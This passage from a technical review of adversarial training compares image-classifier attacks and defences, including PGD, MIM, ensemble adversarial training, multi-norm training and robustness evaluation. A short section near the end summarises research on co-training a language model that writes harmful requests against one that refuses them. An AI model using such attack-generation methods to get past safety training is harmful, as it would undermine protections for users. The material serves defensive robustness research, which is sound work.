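AVG trains on a higher loss than PGD alone only if the other attacks find higher losses than PGD on average. For example, if PGD reaches a loss of 2.5 on an image and I-FGSM reaches 2.1, MIM has to reach more than 2.9. If MIM's loss is lower than that, the mixture makes training easier. The same is true of random choice and batch division over many images.

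I-FGSM is more likely than MIM to lower the average. Kurakin and colleagues say in their competition report that a random start improves I-FGSM significantly. MIM is also at a disadvantage when PGD uses longer steps, because with MIM's usual step size a pixel value can reach the edge of the budget only by moving in the same direction at every step.

MAX never trains on a lower loss than PGD alone, and it trains on a higher loss whenever I-FGSM or MIM finds one. The restart experiment suggests that the gain is usually small. If the final losses for an image followed a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of three PGD runs would exceed a single run by about 0.85σ on average, which is small if the losses are tightly concentrated. A different algorithm can add more than this only where it avoids a systematic weakness of PGD.

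Mądry and colleagues remark that using several adversaries approximates the inner maximum more exhaustively, which may seem to contradict their case for PGD. The remark holds for MAX but not for AVG, whose loss can fall below that of PGD alone. They made it before presenting the restart experiment, and they did not train on a mixture to test whether the more exhaustive search was worthwhile.

Danskin's theorem gives a further reason to prefer MAX, because it applies to the gradient at the worst perturbation. AVG also includes gradients from weaker perturbations, so its updates may not follow the direction that lowers the worst-case loss fastest. This matters less if the attacks find separate loss peaks of about the same height, because each peak is then nearly the worst case and averaging trains on them together.

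### Why iterative training failed in 2016 and worked in 2017

The case for one strong attack holds only if training on iterative examples can make a network robust. When Kurakin and colleagues tried such training on ImageNet in 2016, the network gained no robustness. But a year later, Mądry and colleagues reported that training on PGD produced networks that resisted iterative attacks, and they noted the contrast with the earlier result.

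Their experiments differed in many ways. Kurakin and colleagues describe their training settings for one-step attacks but say little about the iterative runs, so the left-hand column below is based on the assumption that they used the same settings for both.

| | Kurakin and colleagues | Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 10 classes |
| Network | Inception v3 | ResNet with layers ten times as wide |
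| Adversarial share of the loss | about 23% | 100% |
| Budget in pixel values | random from 0 to 16, about 5.8 on average | 8 |
| Start | clean image | random point |
| Step size | 1 | 2 |

Both papers point to the network's capacity, which is roughly the complexity of the functions it can learn. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that resisting such a large class of inputs might require much larger models. They had some evidence from one-step training, where adding two blocks of layers to Inception v3 raised accuracy under attack from 73.5% to 75.4% at ε = 2. The larger network also lost less clean accuracy, 0.6 points instead of 0.8.

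Mądry and colleagues tested capacity more directly. They started with a tiny MNIST network, with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubled its size. The small networks could learn to classify clean digits, but under PGD training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks learned to resist the attack, and the loss on adversarial examples fell as capacity grew. Robustness takes more capacity because the classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed perturbations around each image, not just the images themselves, and this can require a much more complicated boundary.

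The training objective can explain the small networks' behaviour. A network that ignores its input and gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and no perturbation can raise it. If a small network can't get its worst-case loss below 2.3, ignoring the image is the best it can do. Mixing in weaker attacks through AVG might let such a network learn something useful, but only because the mixture requires less robustness.

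Capacity probably doesn't explain the whole difference. PGD training later worked on ImageNet too. Rice and colleagues' best network kept about 37% accuracy under attack, although their smaller budget of 4/255 made the task easier. The attack in the 2016 experiments may also have been weak, since Kurakin and colleagues' I-FGSM did much less damage to an ordinary Inception v3 than Dong and colleagues' later version. Training on the weaker version would have left the network untrained against many harmful perturbations. However, the iterative least-likely attack in the same 2016 paper fooled the ordinary network almost every time, and Kurakin and colleagues don't specify which iterative attack they used in training.

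Kurakin and colleagues compared several shares of adversarial images only with a one-step attack, so we don't know whether a larger share would have helped iterative training. The failure in 2016 is therefore weak evidence against iterative training. It is no evidence for mixing attacks, because training on a mixture would have had the same limits on capacity and the same large share of clean images.

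### The objection from attack signatures

Neural networks can often identify which attack produced an adversarial example, which might seem surprising if I-FGSM, MIM and PGD all search for the same thing. This suggests that each attack has a signature, a regular pattern in its perturbations, and a model trained on one attack might learn only that pattern.

Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD, DeepFool, an adversarial patch, and the L2 and L-infinity versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack. They then trained a classifier to name the attack or recognise a clean image. Given only the image, the classifier was right 57.5% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among the six classes. Its accuracy rose to 94.2% when it also received the perturbation, and was the same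 when it received a second network's estimate of the perturbation from the attacked image. The image therefore contains the information needed to identify the attack, but a classifier given only the image doesn't extract all of it.

Nicholson and Emanuele (2023) report a higher figure in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*. They used FGSM, PGD with an L-infinity limit, PGD with an L2 limit, and the Square attack, which uses the model's outputs but not its gradients. They ran each attack at four budgets and added a universal patch as a seventeenth class. Their classifier identified both the attack and the budget with 99.4% accuracy from the perturbation, but only 54.8% from the attacked image.

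#### Which attacks the classifiers could tell apart

Most of these attacks differ far more from one another than I-FGSM, MIM and PGD do. A patch changes one region of the image, while PGD can change every pixel. DeepFool searches for the smallest change that produces an error, so it need not use the whole budget. FGSM is the attack in the second study most similar to PGD, but it is easy to recognize because it changes nearly every pixel value by exactly ε.

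Three other attribution studies also compared attacks, but none compared I-FGSM, MIM and PGD with one another. *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (Dotter, Xie and colleagues, 2021) compared FGSM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. Its classifier was between 50% and 78% accurate on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 33%. *Scalable Attribution of Adversarial Attacks via Multi-Task Learning* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2023) compared FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner on five target networks, and its classifier identified the attack and the network together with 99.7% accuracy on MNIST. Wang and colleagues sorted attacks by the information they use: gradients, output scores or predicted labels.

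Two papers do include both I-FGSM and PGD. In *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli applied twelve attacks with many settings to 100 CIFAR-10 images and grouped the attacks by twelve measures of how they changed the images. A few attacks with very similar formulas fell into the same group, but other similar ones did not. They concluded that researchers should not drop an attack from a test just because it resembles another. That is sound advice for testing, but they did not train any model on the attacks.

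*CausAdv* (2024) describes a method for detecting adversarial images by checking which of a network's filters contribute to its prediction. At ε = 8 the method detected every I-FGSM image but not every PGD image, and at ε = 16 it detected all of both. The two attacks can therefore differ in how easily they are detected at the same budget, but their step sizes or other settings could explain the difference as well as PGD's random start could.

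I-FGSM and PGD also change pixel values by different amounts, as their formulas predict. With ε = 8 and ten steps of 0.8 from the clean image, I-FGSM and MIM almost always change a pixel value by a multiple of 1.6. PGD can change it by any amount up to 8, because it starts from a random offset. A few lines of code could distinguish PGD from the other two in unrounded images. This difference comes from the arithmetic of the steps and has no obvious connection to how hard the images are to classify.

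#### Why a signature is not enough

A model can resist one attack and fail on another only if the two attacks produce perturbations with different distributions. Even when they differ, training on the second attack helps only if it still finds high losses after the model has learned to resist the first.

Classifiers can tell FGSM and PGD apart, even at budgets as small as 1/255 in the study by Nicholson and Emanuele, yet PGD is not always much more useful for training. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, training on an FGSM variant gave little protection against I-FGSM on Fashion-MNIST, but on CIFAR-10, with a smaller budget, it worked nearly as well as PGD training. Mądry and colleagues suggest a likely reason, which is that the loss is often close to linear within a small budget, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD.

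Different perturbations can also exploit the same weakness. Nicholson and Emanuele found that PGD and the Square attack tended to push images of a given class towards the same wrong labels, so their classifier probably wasn't using those labels to recognise the attacks. For example, both attacks most often made the network mislabel a tench, a kind of fish, as the same other class. They concluded that the wrong labels depend mainly on the decision boundaries of the attacked network. Moving such a boundary could protect against both attacks, even if only one supplied the training examples.

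If defenders had to add a training attack for every recognisable signature, they would need to train on every step size and every number of steps, because the settings of a single algorithm leave signatures too. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, made PGD images with step sizes of 1 or 3 pixel values, 8 or 16 steps, and two source networks. Their best classifier identified the full combination for at least 95% of the images in each class. The source network's signature also suggests that PGD examples change during training, since each update produces a slightly different network for PGD to attack.

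Souri and colleagues offer a stronger version of the objection. They measured which parameters of the attacked network were most responsible for its errors, and found that different attacks affected different parts of the network. Training on one attack might therefore repair only some of those parts. But PGD was the only one of the three attacks in their comparison, which is the same limitation their classifier had.

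A signature would also have to help the model classify the image. In label leaking, FGSM's pattern helped because it could reveal the true label. The signatures in the attribution studies reveal the algorithm, not what is in the image. If a model did learn to answer correctly whenever it recognised PGD's usual pattern, perturbations with that pattern would have a low loss. PGD recomputes its gradient after every step, so it could often move away from the pattern towards a more damaging perturbation. FGSM can't do this because it computes its only gradient at the clean image, before the pattern exists. The attribution studies don't test this kind of adaptation, because hiding a signature gave their attacks no advantage.

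## The case for other kinds of diversity: source models, norms and attack families

I-FGSM, MIM and PGD all search the same set of perturbations, but a defender can also train on other examples. The defender can compute perturbations on other models, so that the model being trained can't weaken them. The defender can also allow other kinds of change, such as large changes to a few pixels or a small rotation, which no L-infinity attack would find.

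### Perturbations from fixed source models

Tramèr et al. proposed ensemble adversarial training to avoid the degenerate minimum, in which a model lowers its training loss by making the attack fail. A model can do this because its parameters θ affect both the loss and the attack that computes the perturbation. Ensemble adversarial training removes the second dependence for part of the data by using perturbations computed on other, already trained models. If δⱼ is computed on model j, the loss on that example is L(θ, x + δⱼ, y), and changing θ does not alter δⱼ. The model can therefore lower this loss only by labelling the perturbed image correctly. Since adversarial examples often transfer between models, δⱼ should still be a reasonable approximation of the worst perturbation for the model in training.

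In the ImageNet runs, each batch used a source model picked at random from the current model and two or three fixed ones. One-step adversarial examples, which push the image towards the least likely label, replaced half the images in the batch. One-step perturbations computed on a fixed model depend only on the image, so a defender can compute them once and store them. With n sources, only about one batch in n then needs a fresh attack gradient. However, Inception v3 needed 280 epochs, compared with 187 for ordinary adversarial training, partly because of a smaller batch size.

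### A bound on future attackers

The method comes with a theorem borrowed from domain adaptation, the study of models that train on some distributions of data and face another. Let A₁, …, A_k be the distributions of adversarial examples from k fixed sources, and A* the distribution that a future attacker will produce. For simplicity, the theorem assumes training on N examples from the fixed sources alone. With probability at least 1 − ρ, every model h that training could produce satisfies

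$$\big|\hat R(h) - R^*(h)\big| \;\le\; \mathrm{disc} + 2R_N + O\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln(1/\rho)}{N}}\right).$$

Here R̂ is the average loss on the training examples and R* the expected loss on the future attacker's examples. R_N measures how flexible the class of models is, and it shrinks to zero as N grows. The remaining term is the discrepancy between the training sources and the future attacker:

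$$\mathrm{disc} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sup_{h_1,h_2}\Big|\Pr_{A_j}[h_1=h_2]-\Pr_{A^*}[h_1=h_2]\Big| .$$

For each source, the discrepancy distance uses the two models whose rate of agreement changes most between that source's examples and the future attacker's. Tramèr et al. state informally that a model that resists its training sources has bounded error against a future attacker who is not much stronger, on average, than those sources.

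Because the discrepancy is an average over sources, an extra source lowers it only if that source resembles the future attacker more than the existing ones do on average. The theorem also assumes that A* is independent of the trained model. A white-box attacker computes perturbations on h itself, so the bound doesn't apply to white-box attacks. It also doesn't cover training on I-FGSM, MIM and PGD examples from the current model, because their distributions change with every update. The discrepancy is hard to compute for large networks, so the theorem is more useful for explaining the method than for predicting how well it will work.

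### What the extra sources contributed

The table gives error rates on ImageNet at a budget of about 16 pixel values. The last column is the highest error among 20 transfer attacks, all computed on networks not used in training.

| Network | Training | Clean | One-step attack, own gradients | Worst transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3 | adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
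| Inception v3 | two fixed sources added | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3 | three fixed sources added | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 44.4% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | two fixed sources added | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Two fixed sources reduced the worst transfer error by about seven points on both networks. A third source reduced it by another 0.6 points, which is close to the sampling error for the 10,000 test images. Adding the third source also raised the error under attacks computed from the network's own gradients by 13 points, because the current model supplied a quarter of the adversarial batches instead of a third.

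Tramèr et al. concluded that most of the benefit comes from separating the attack from the model being trained, and that diversity adds only marginally to it. Their MNIST results mostly agree. For one architecture, training with a single fixed network of the same type lowered the worst transfer error from 10.8% to 6.6%, and using three fixed networks of mixed types lowered it to 6.5%. For another, a single network lowered the error from 8.9% to 6.8%, but with three it was 8.8%. The additional sources therefore removed almost all of the gain in worst-case error, though the average error over the attacks still fell slightly. Ensemble adversarial training, the best-known ensemble method, is thus rather weak evidence that diversity itself helps.

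Ensemble adversarial training reduced gradient masking. On the Inception v3 networks trained with two and three fixed source models, the one-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the loss that an iterative attack found, up from 7% after ordinary adversarial training. But iterative attacks that used the network's own gradients succeeded about as often as before, so the method protects mainly against attackers who don't have the network's parameters.

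That was the setting of the NIPS 2017 contest, where the Inception-ResNet v2 network came first of 70 entries in the opening round. It averaged 95.3% accuracy on a deliberately easy set of images, compared with 89.9% for the runner-up. Most of the final entries then built on the released network. Average accuracy was a poor guide to worst-case accuracy. The eventual winner also averaged 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The best worst-case accuracy was 53.6%, from an entry that randomly perturbed each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained network.

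### MIM against ensemble-trained networks

FGSM was the strongest transfer attack in the tests by Tramèr et al., because the iterative attacks transferred poorly. MIM removed that protection, at least in part. Dong and colleagues first computed perturbations on an ordinary Inception v3, and these fooled the three ensemble-trained networks on only 15.1%, 15.2% and 7.8% of images. They then attacked six networks at once. At each step they averaged the networks' logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities, and took the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the average:

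$$l(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, l_k(x), \qquad w_k = \tfrac{1}{K}.$$

Averaging logits worked better than averaging probabilities or losses. In a smaller test with three source networks, MIM fooled an ordinary Inception v3 on 87.9% of images with averaged logits, 83.3% with averaged probabilities and 81.9% with averaged losses.

The next table shows attack success rates with six source networks, a budget of ε = 16, and 20 steps for the iterative attacks. The target was never among the sources.

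| Target network | FGSM | I-FGSM | MIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, two fixed sources | 15.4% | 18.6% | 37.6% |
| Inception v3, three fixed sources | 15.0% | 18.7% | 40.3% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, two fixed sources | 6.4% | 9.9% | 23.3% |

Dong and colleagues emphasise that MIM fooled one of these defences in more than 40% of cases. It did not reach that figure on the other two, but this was still a large increase over the earlier tests. In those earlier tests, the most effective transfer attack fooled only about 12% of the images that the three-source network had labelled correctly, assuming that every image the network got wrong without an attack was also wrong under attack.

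The attacker had a considerable advantage because the six sources always included the other two ensemble-trained networks. The result doesn't contradict the theorem, since this attack was much stronger than the one-step attacks used in training. With the same six sources, MIM succeeded more than twice as often as I-FGSM on all three targets. This strengthens the case for including MIM when a defender trains on stored perturbations from fixed models.

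Dong and colleagues also ran the six-network attack under an L2 budget that allows every perturbation the L-infinity budget does, and many others. MIM's success rate on the three defences rose to between 56% and 67%.

### Robustness in more than one norm

Unlike an L-infinity budget, an L1 budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, so an attacker can concentrate the changes on a few pixels. A model may resist one kind of change but have almost no resistance to the other. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 network on L-infinity PGD with ε = 4/255. It had 71.0% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 16.4% under L1 attacks with a budget of 2000/255. Improving the L-infinity search would not have closed this gap, because most of the harmful L1 perturbations lie outside the region it searches.

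They also proved that it can be impossible to resist both. Their example has two equally likely labels, y = +1 and y = −1. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η is a constant divided by √d. The L-infinity attacker can change each feature by up to 2η, and the L1 attacker can make changes whose absolute values add up to at most 2.

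The L-infinity attacker can shift every weak feature by 2η, which moves the means from yη to −yη, and leave x₀ alone. The L1 attacker can spend the entire budget on x₀ and flip its sign. Now compare an input with label +1 after the L-infinity attack and an input with label −1 after the L1 attack. In both, x₀ equals +1 with probability p₀ and the weak features have mean −η. The two have exactly the same distribution, so whatever share of the first kind a classifier labels +1, it mislabels the same share of the second. The argument also works with the labels exchanged. Averaged over the two attacks, every classifier therefore has an error rate of at least 1/2:

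$$\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{error}_{\infty}+\mathrm{error}_{1}\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12 .$$

A classifier that ignores its input does equally well. For L-infinity changes combined with small rotations and shifts, the bound is only slightly weaker, 1/2 − O(1/√N), where N is the number of positions the attacker can move the strong feature to. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data are much more complicated, so the proof doesn't show that the conflict is inevitable in practice.

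If I-FGSM, MIM and PGD share a budget, mixing them can't create this conflict, but it doesn't widen the model's protection either.

### The shortfall of AVG and MAX

The table shows how AVG and MAX performed on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity and L1 attacks. AVG trains on every attack's result, while MAX trains only on the worst. "Either" means the attacker may choose the more damaging norm for each image.

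| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| L1 only | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| AVG | 91.1% | 64.1% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| MAX | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

Against each norm, MAX scored about four or five points lower than the network trained on that norm alone. If the two specialised networks' errors overlapped as much as possible, a single network that matched both would have 66.2% accuracy against either attack. MAX was five points below that and AVG was seven below. Training on L1 alone already gave 53.1%, so much of the improvement over L-infinity training came from using L1.

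Pairing L-infinity attacks with rotations and shifts gave similar results. MAX had 69.6% accuracy under L-infinity attacks and 75.2% under rotations and shifts, while the specialised networks had 71.0% and 82.5%. MAX fell further behind the specialised networks on MNIST with three norms. Networks trained separately on L-infinity, L1 and L2 attacks had 91.1%, 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy under the attack they were trained on. MAX had 71.7%, 62.6% and 56.0%, and 52.4% when the attacker could choose among the three.

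Gradient masking explains part of the MNIST result, even though all the training attacks were iterative. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0, and the L-infinity network had learned first-layer filters that output nothing until a pixel value exceeds ε. An L-infinity attack can't raise a zero pixel past that threshold. An L1 or L2 attack can, but the gradient through the filter is zero below the threshold, so it doesn't guide PGD across. Attacks that use only the predicted labels found perturbations that PGD had missed. Networks trained with AVG and MAX on all three norms learned the same kind of filter.

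The L-infinity network even had a lower loss under gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, so the masked solution achieved a better value of the training objective than real L1 and L2 robustness did. This is the clearest case of the degenerate minimum under iterative attacks. It suggests that adding a gradient-free attack to a mixture of gradient attacks would be useful. Tramèr and Boneh mention this option but warn that it takes a lot of computation.

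Training a network against each kind of change separately may still leave it vulnerable to combinations. When the attacker could split the budget between an L-infinity perturbation and a rotation, the MAX network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65.7% to 56.0%. Splitting it between L-infinity and L1 lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

### Multi steepest descent

AVG and MAX run a separate attack for each norm, and none of these attacks makes use of the space that the other norms allow. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, combined the norms within a single attack, multi steepest descent (MSD):

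```
MSD(x, y, budgets ε_p, step sizes α_p, T)
    δ ← 0
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of the loss at x + δ
        for each norm p:
            δ_p ← δ + the steepest step of size α_p in norm p
            project δ_p onto the budget ε_p
        δ ← the δ_p with the highest loss
    return δ
```

For a given size, the steepest step is the one that raises a linear loss the most. In the L-infinity norm this is the sign step, α sign(g), and in the L2 norm it is a step of length α along g. In the L1 norm the step changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient. Changing one value at a time is slow, so in practice the L1 step changes several.

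Suppose the gradient for three pixel values is (4, 1, 1) and the loss is close to linear over one step. An L-infinity step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, an L2 step of 0.15 raises it by 0.15 × √18, or about 0.64, and an L1 step of 0.2 raises it by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. If projection doesn't alter these steps, MSD takes the L1 step. It then computes a new gradient and compares the norms again, so a perturbation can begin with an L1 step and continue with an L2 one. If the L1 step were 0.15, it would raise the loss by only 0.6, and MSD would take the L2 step. Maini and colleagues use the relative step sizes to correct a model that favours one norm.

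The candidate steps all start from the same point, so they can share one gradient. Ten steps with three norms therefore take ten gradients and 30 loss evaluations, while MAX uses 30 gradients for three ten-step attacks.

On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, the results were as follows.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
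| L-infinity only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| L2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| MAX | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| AVG | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

MSD lost less than three points of L-infinity accuracy and gained more than 30 against an attacker free to choose the norm. AVG and MSD also did better under L2 attacks than the network trained on L2 alone, so resisting several norms doesn't always reduce accuracy on each. MAX targets the worst case most directly, but here it did worse than AVG. On MNIST, MAX did better than AVG, with 42.1% against 34.9%, and MSD reached 58.4%.

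These comparisons depend heavily on how well the older recipes are tuned and which attacks the test includes. Tramèr and Boneh had reported 52.4% accuracy for MAX on MNIST with the same three budgets, ten points more than Maini and colleagues measured for their own version of MAX, though the test attacks were different. In a search over training settings on MNIST, only 10% of the MAX runs exceeded 40% accuracy, whereas about 40% of the MSD runs exceeded 50%. Nearly all the networks passed 50% against gradient attacks alone, so masking again accounted for most of the failures. MSD seems easier to train well, which may matter more in practice than its best score.

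### Adding attacks after training

AVG, MAX and MSD all require the defender to know every attack in advance. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025), Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues studied a defender who learns of new attacks one at a time and fine-tunes the existing model on each. They first trained a network against L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They then fine-tuned it for ten epochs each on StAdv, which distorts the image spatially, on L-infinity attacks, and on ReColor, which shifts colours.

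Fine-tuning on the newest attack alone made the network forget the earlier ones. L2 accuracy fell from 69.7% to 45.5% after the StAdv stage, and StAdv accuracy fell from 54.5% to 11.2% after the L-infinity stage. Their remedy is a penalty on how far an attack can move the logits h(x), averaged over the m training images:

$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\big\|h(x')-h(x_i)\big\|_2 ,$$

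where C(xᵢ) is the set of altered images that the current training attack may produce. The reasoning is simple. If neither of two attacks can move the logits far from their clean values, the loss under each stays close to the clean loss, so the two losses are also close to each other. With the penalty, L2 accuracy fell only to 62.2% after the StAdv stage.

Dai and colleagues then compared their full procedure, which also revisits earlier attacks during fine-tuning, with training on all four attacks from the start.

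| Training | Average over four attacks | Worst of the four per image | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAX | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |
| AVG | 54.5% | 30.4% | 51.6 |
| One attack at random per batch | 54.3% | 30.8% | 13.2 |
| Continual training with the penalty | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |

MAX still gave the best worst-case accuracy but took more than twice as long to train as the continual method. The continual method's lead in average accuracy did not extend to CIFAR-100 or ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Random choice matched AVG in about a quarter of the training time, even with attacks this different.

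The result that fits the diversity view least well comes from the first stage, when the network had trained only on L2 attacks. With a strong penalty, this training gave 31.3% worst-case accuracy over the four attacks, slightly better than AVG achieved by training on all four. Without the penalty, it gave 1.2%. However, the StAdv and ReColor figures come from a 20-step gradient attack, so gradient masking could have inflated them. In a wider test with twelve attacks and a weaker penalty, worst-case accuracy was only 5.9%, compared with 0.1% without the penalty.

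### One network for each norm

Another approach gives each norm its own network. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist++*, train several copies of the same architecture, for example one on L-infinity attacks and one on L2 attacks, and merge their parameters into a global network. With two copies, the update after each batch is

$$\theta_g \leftarrow 0.999\,\theta_g + 0.001\big(\gamma\theta_1 + (1-\gamma)\theta_2\big),$$

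where γ sets the first copy's share. For the first 75 of 120 epochs the copies train independently. After that, the global parameters replace those of both copies every five epochs, which keeps them from drifting too far apart to merge. Only the global network remains at the end, so the finished model is no larger than usual, although training needs a full set of attack gradients for every norm.

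The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with budgets of 8/255 in L-infinity and 128/255 in L2.

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| AVG | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% |
| MSD | 82.9% | 46.1% | 59.0% |
| Generalist, two norms | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% |
| Generalist, two norms and clean images | 88.0% | 43.2% | 63.4% |

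Wang and colleagues report a "union" accuracy of 55.7% for the two-norm version of Generalist and 52.5% for MSD. But they average the two robust accuracies, whereas Maini and colleagues count an image only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. By that stricter measure, neither network can exceed its L-infinity accuracy, so the two could be nearly tied on this architecture. With a larger network, Generalist had a clearer lead under L-infinity attacks, at 53.3% compared with 46.7% for MSD.

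Some of the gain may come from weight averaging rather than from dividing the norms. The global network is a running average of parameters, and weight averaging alone partly reduces robust overfitting. On ImageNet, the two-norm version improved on ordinary L-infinity training by only about one or two points in each norm.

Training on two norms didn't reliably improve accuracy on images changed in ways outside both norms. On CIFAR-10 images with severe blur, noise and similar damage, the ResNet-18 had 75.2% accuracy after L-infinity training, 74.0% after AVG and 76.4% with the two-norm Generalist.

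### Attack diversity in language-model training

Developers of language models face a related problem when they train one model to write harmful requests and another to refuse them. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) updated the two models in turn with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares each output with others produced for the same task. The attackers became effective, but their attacks grew less varied, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this did not restore the variety. PGD avoids this problem with fairly little computation, because new random starts keep leading it to new perturbations. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may limit the defender's resistance to unfamiliar attacks, although their co-trained defenders reached competitive safety scores. We can't tell from these runs whether more variety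 would have helped, because they don't compare a defender trained against a varied attacker with one trained against a narrow attacker.

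## How robustness is measured

A model's measured robustness depends partly on the attacks used to test it. A model trained on I-FGSM, MIM and PGD may be more robust than one trained on PGD alone against some attacks and less robust against others. Even when the test attacks are the same, the ranking can change with how the results are combined.

### Per-attack, average and worst-case accuracy

Suppose a tester runs K attacks on n test images. Let sₖ(i) be 1 if the model labels image i correctly after attack k, and 0 if it doesn't. An image that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as 0 throughout. The robust accuracy under attack k is

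$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_k(i).$$

The tester can combine the K results by averaging them, or by counting only the images that survive every attack:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} A_k, \qquad A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{k}\, s_k(i).$$

If a model labels ten images correctly and three attacks each fool it on three of them, its accuracy is 70% under each attack and 70% on average. If all three attacks fool it on the same three images, its worst-case accuracy is also 70%. If each attack fools it on a different three, with no overlap, nine of the ten images fail under some attack and the worst-case accuracy is 10%. A reader therefore can't work out the worst case from the per-attack figures.

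True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. It is never higher than the worst-case accuracy, which is the share classified correctly under every attack in the test. Adding an attack either lowers the worst-case accuracy, bringing it closer to the true value, or leaves it unchanged. Adding a weak attack, however, raises the average accuracy across attacks.

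An attacker can try several attacks on an image and keep whichever works, so the relevant figure for security is the worst case across attacks on each image. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend reporting this figure, partly for this reason, but note that the strongest single attack often gives a very similar one.

Papers still commonly report robust accuracy averaged across norms. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (Lin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) leads with a 26.45% improvement over adversarial training on this measure. Such an average can hide a near-total failure in one norm. The L-infinity-trained network of Maini and colleagues averaged 41.3% over three norms, but achieved only 15.6% against an attacker who could choose among them.

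### Why the training attacks make a poor test

If a model was trained on I-FGSM, MIM and PGD, high accuracy under those three attacks is weak evidence that it is robust, just as low training loss is weak evidence of accuracy on new data. The model may have learned to make these particular attacks fail. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the attack used in training probably overestimates robustness, even if it was the strongest attack known, because training has tuned the model against it.

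The three attacks are too similar to serve as independent tests of robustness. Carlini and colleagues call I-FGSM "nearly identical" to PGD apart from the random start, and advise testers to run one of the two alongside a different kind of attack. MIM differs a little more, but it follows the gradient of the same loss. If that gradient is zero or misleading around an image, all three are likely to fail there.

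*Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) tested its defence against I-FGSM, the momentum iterative method and PGD. These attacks reduced accuracy more than FGSM did, and white-box attacks reduced it more than black-box ones, which the paper took as evidence against gradient masking. It reported 32.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) measured 0.28% for the same defence. An improved version of PGD with the ordinary cross-entropy loss alone reduced accuracy to 8.2%, so the original attacks were probably too weak as well as too similar.

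A test on I-FGSM, MIM and PGD also favours a model trained on the mixture over one trained on PGD alone, because the PGD model was trained on only one of the three attacks.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack from four attacks that need no tuning for each new model. Two are versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and one uses no gradients.

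#### APGD and the choice of step size

Ordinary PGD keeps the same step size whether or not the loss is rising. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with steps of 2ε, long enough to cross the whole allowed range, and shortens them when progress stalls.

```
APGD(x, y, ε, T)
    η ← 2ε
    repeat T times:
        z ← project(x_adv + η · sign(gradient at x_adv))
        x_adv ← project(x_adv + 0.75 · (z − x_adv)
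                              + 0.25 · (last change in x_adv))
        keep a record of the point with the highest loss so far
        at a checkpoint, if progress has stalled:
            η ← η / 2
            x_adv ← the point with the highest loss so far
    return the point with the highest loss
```

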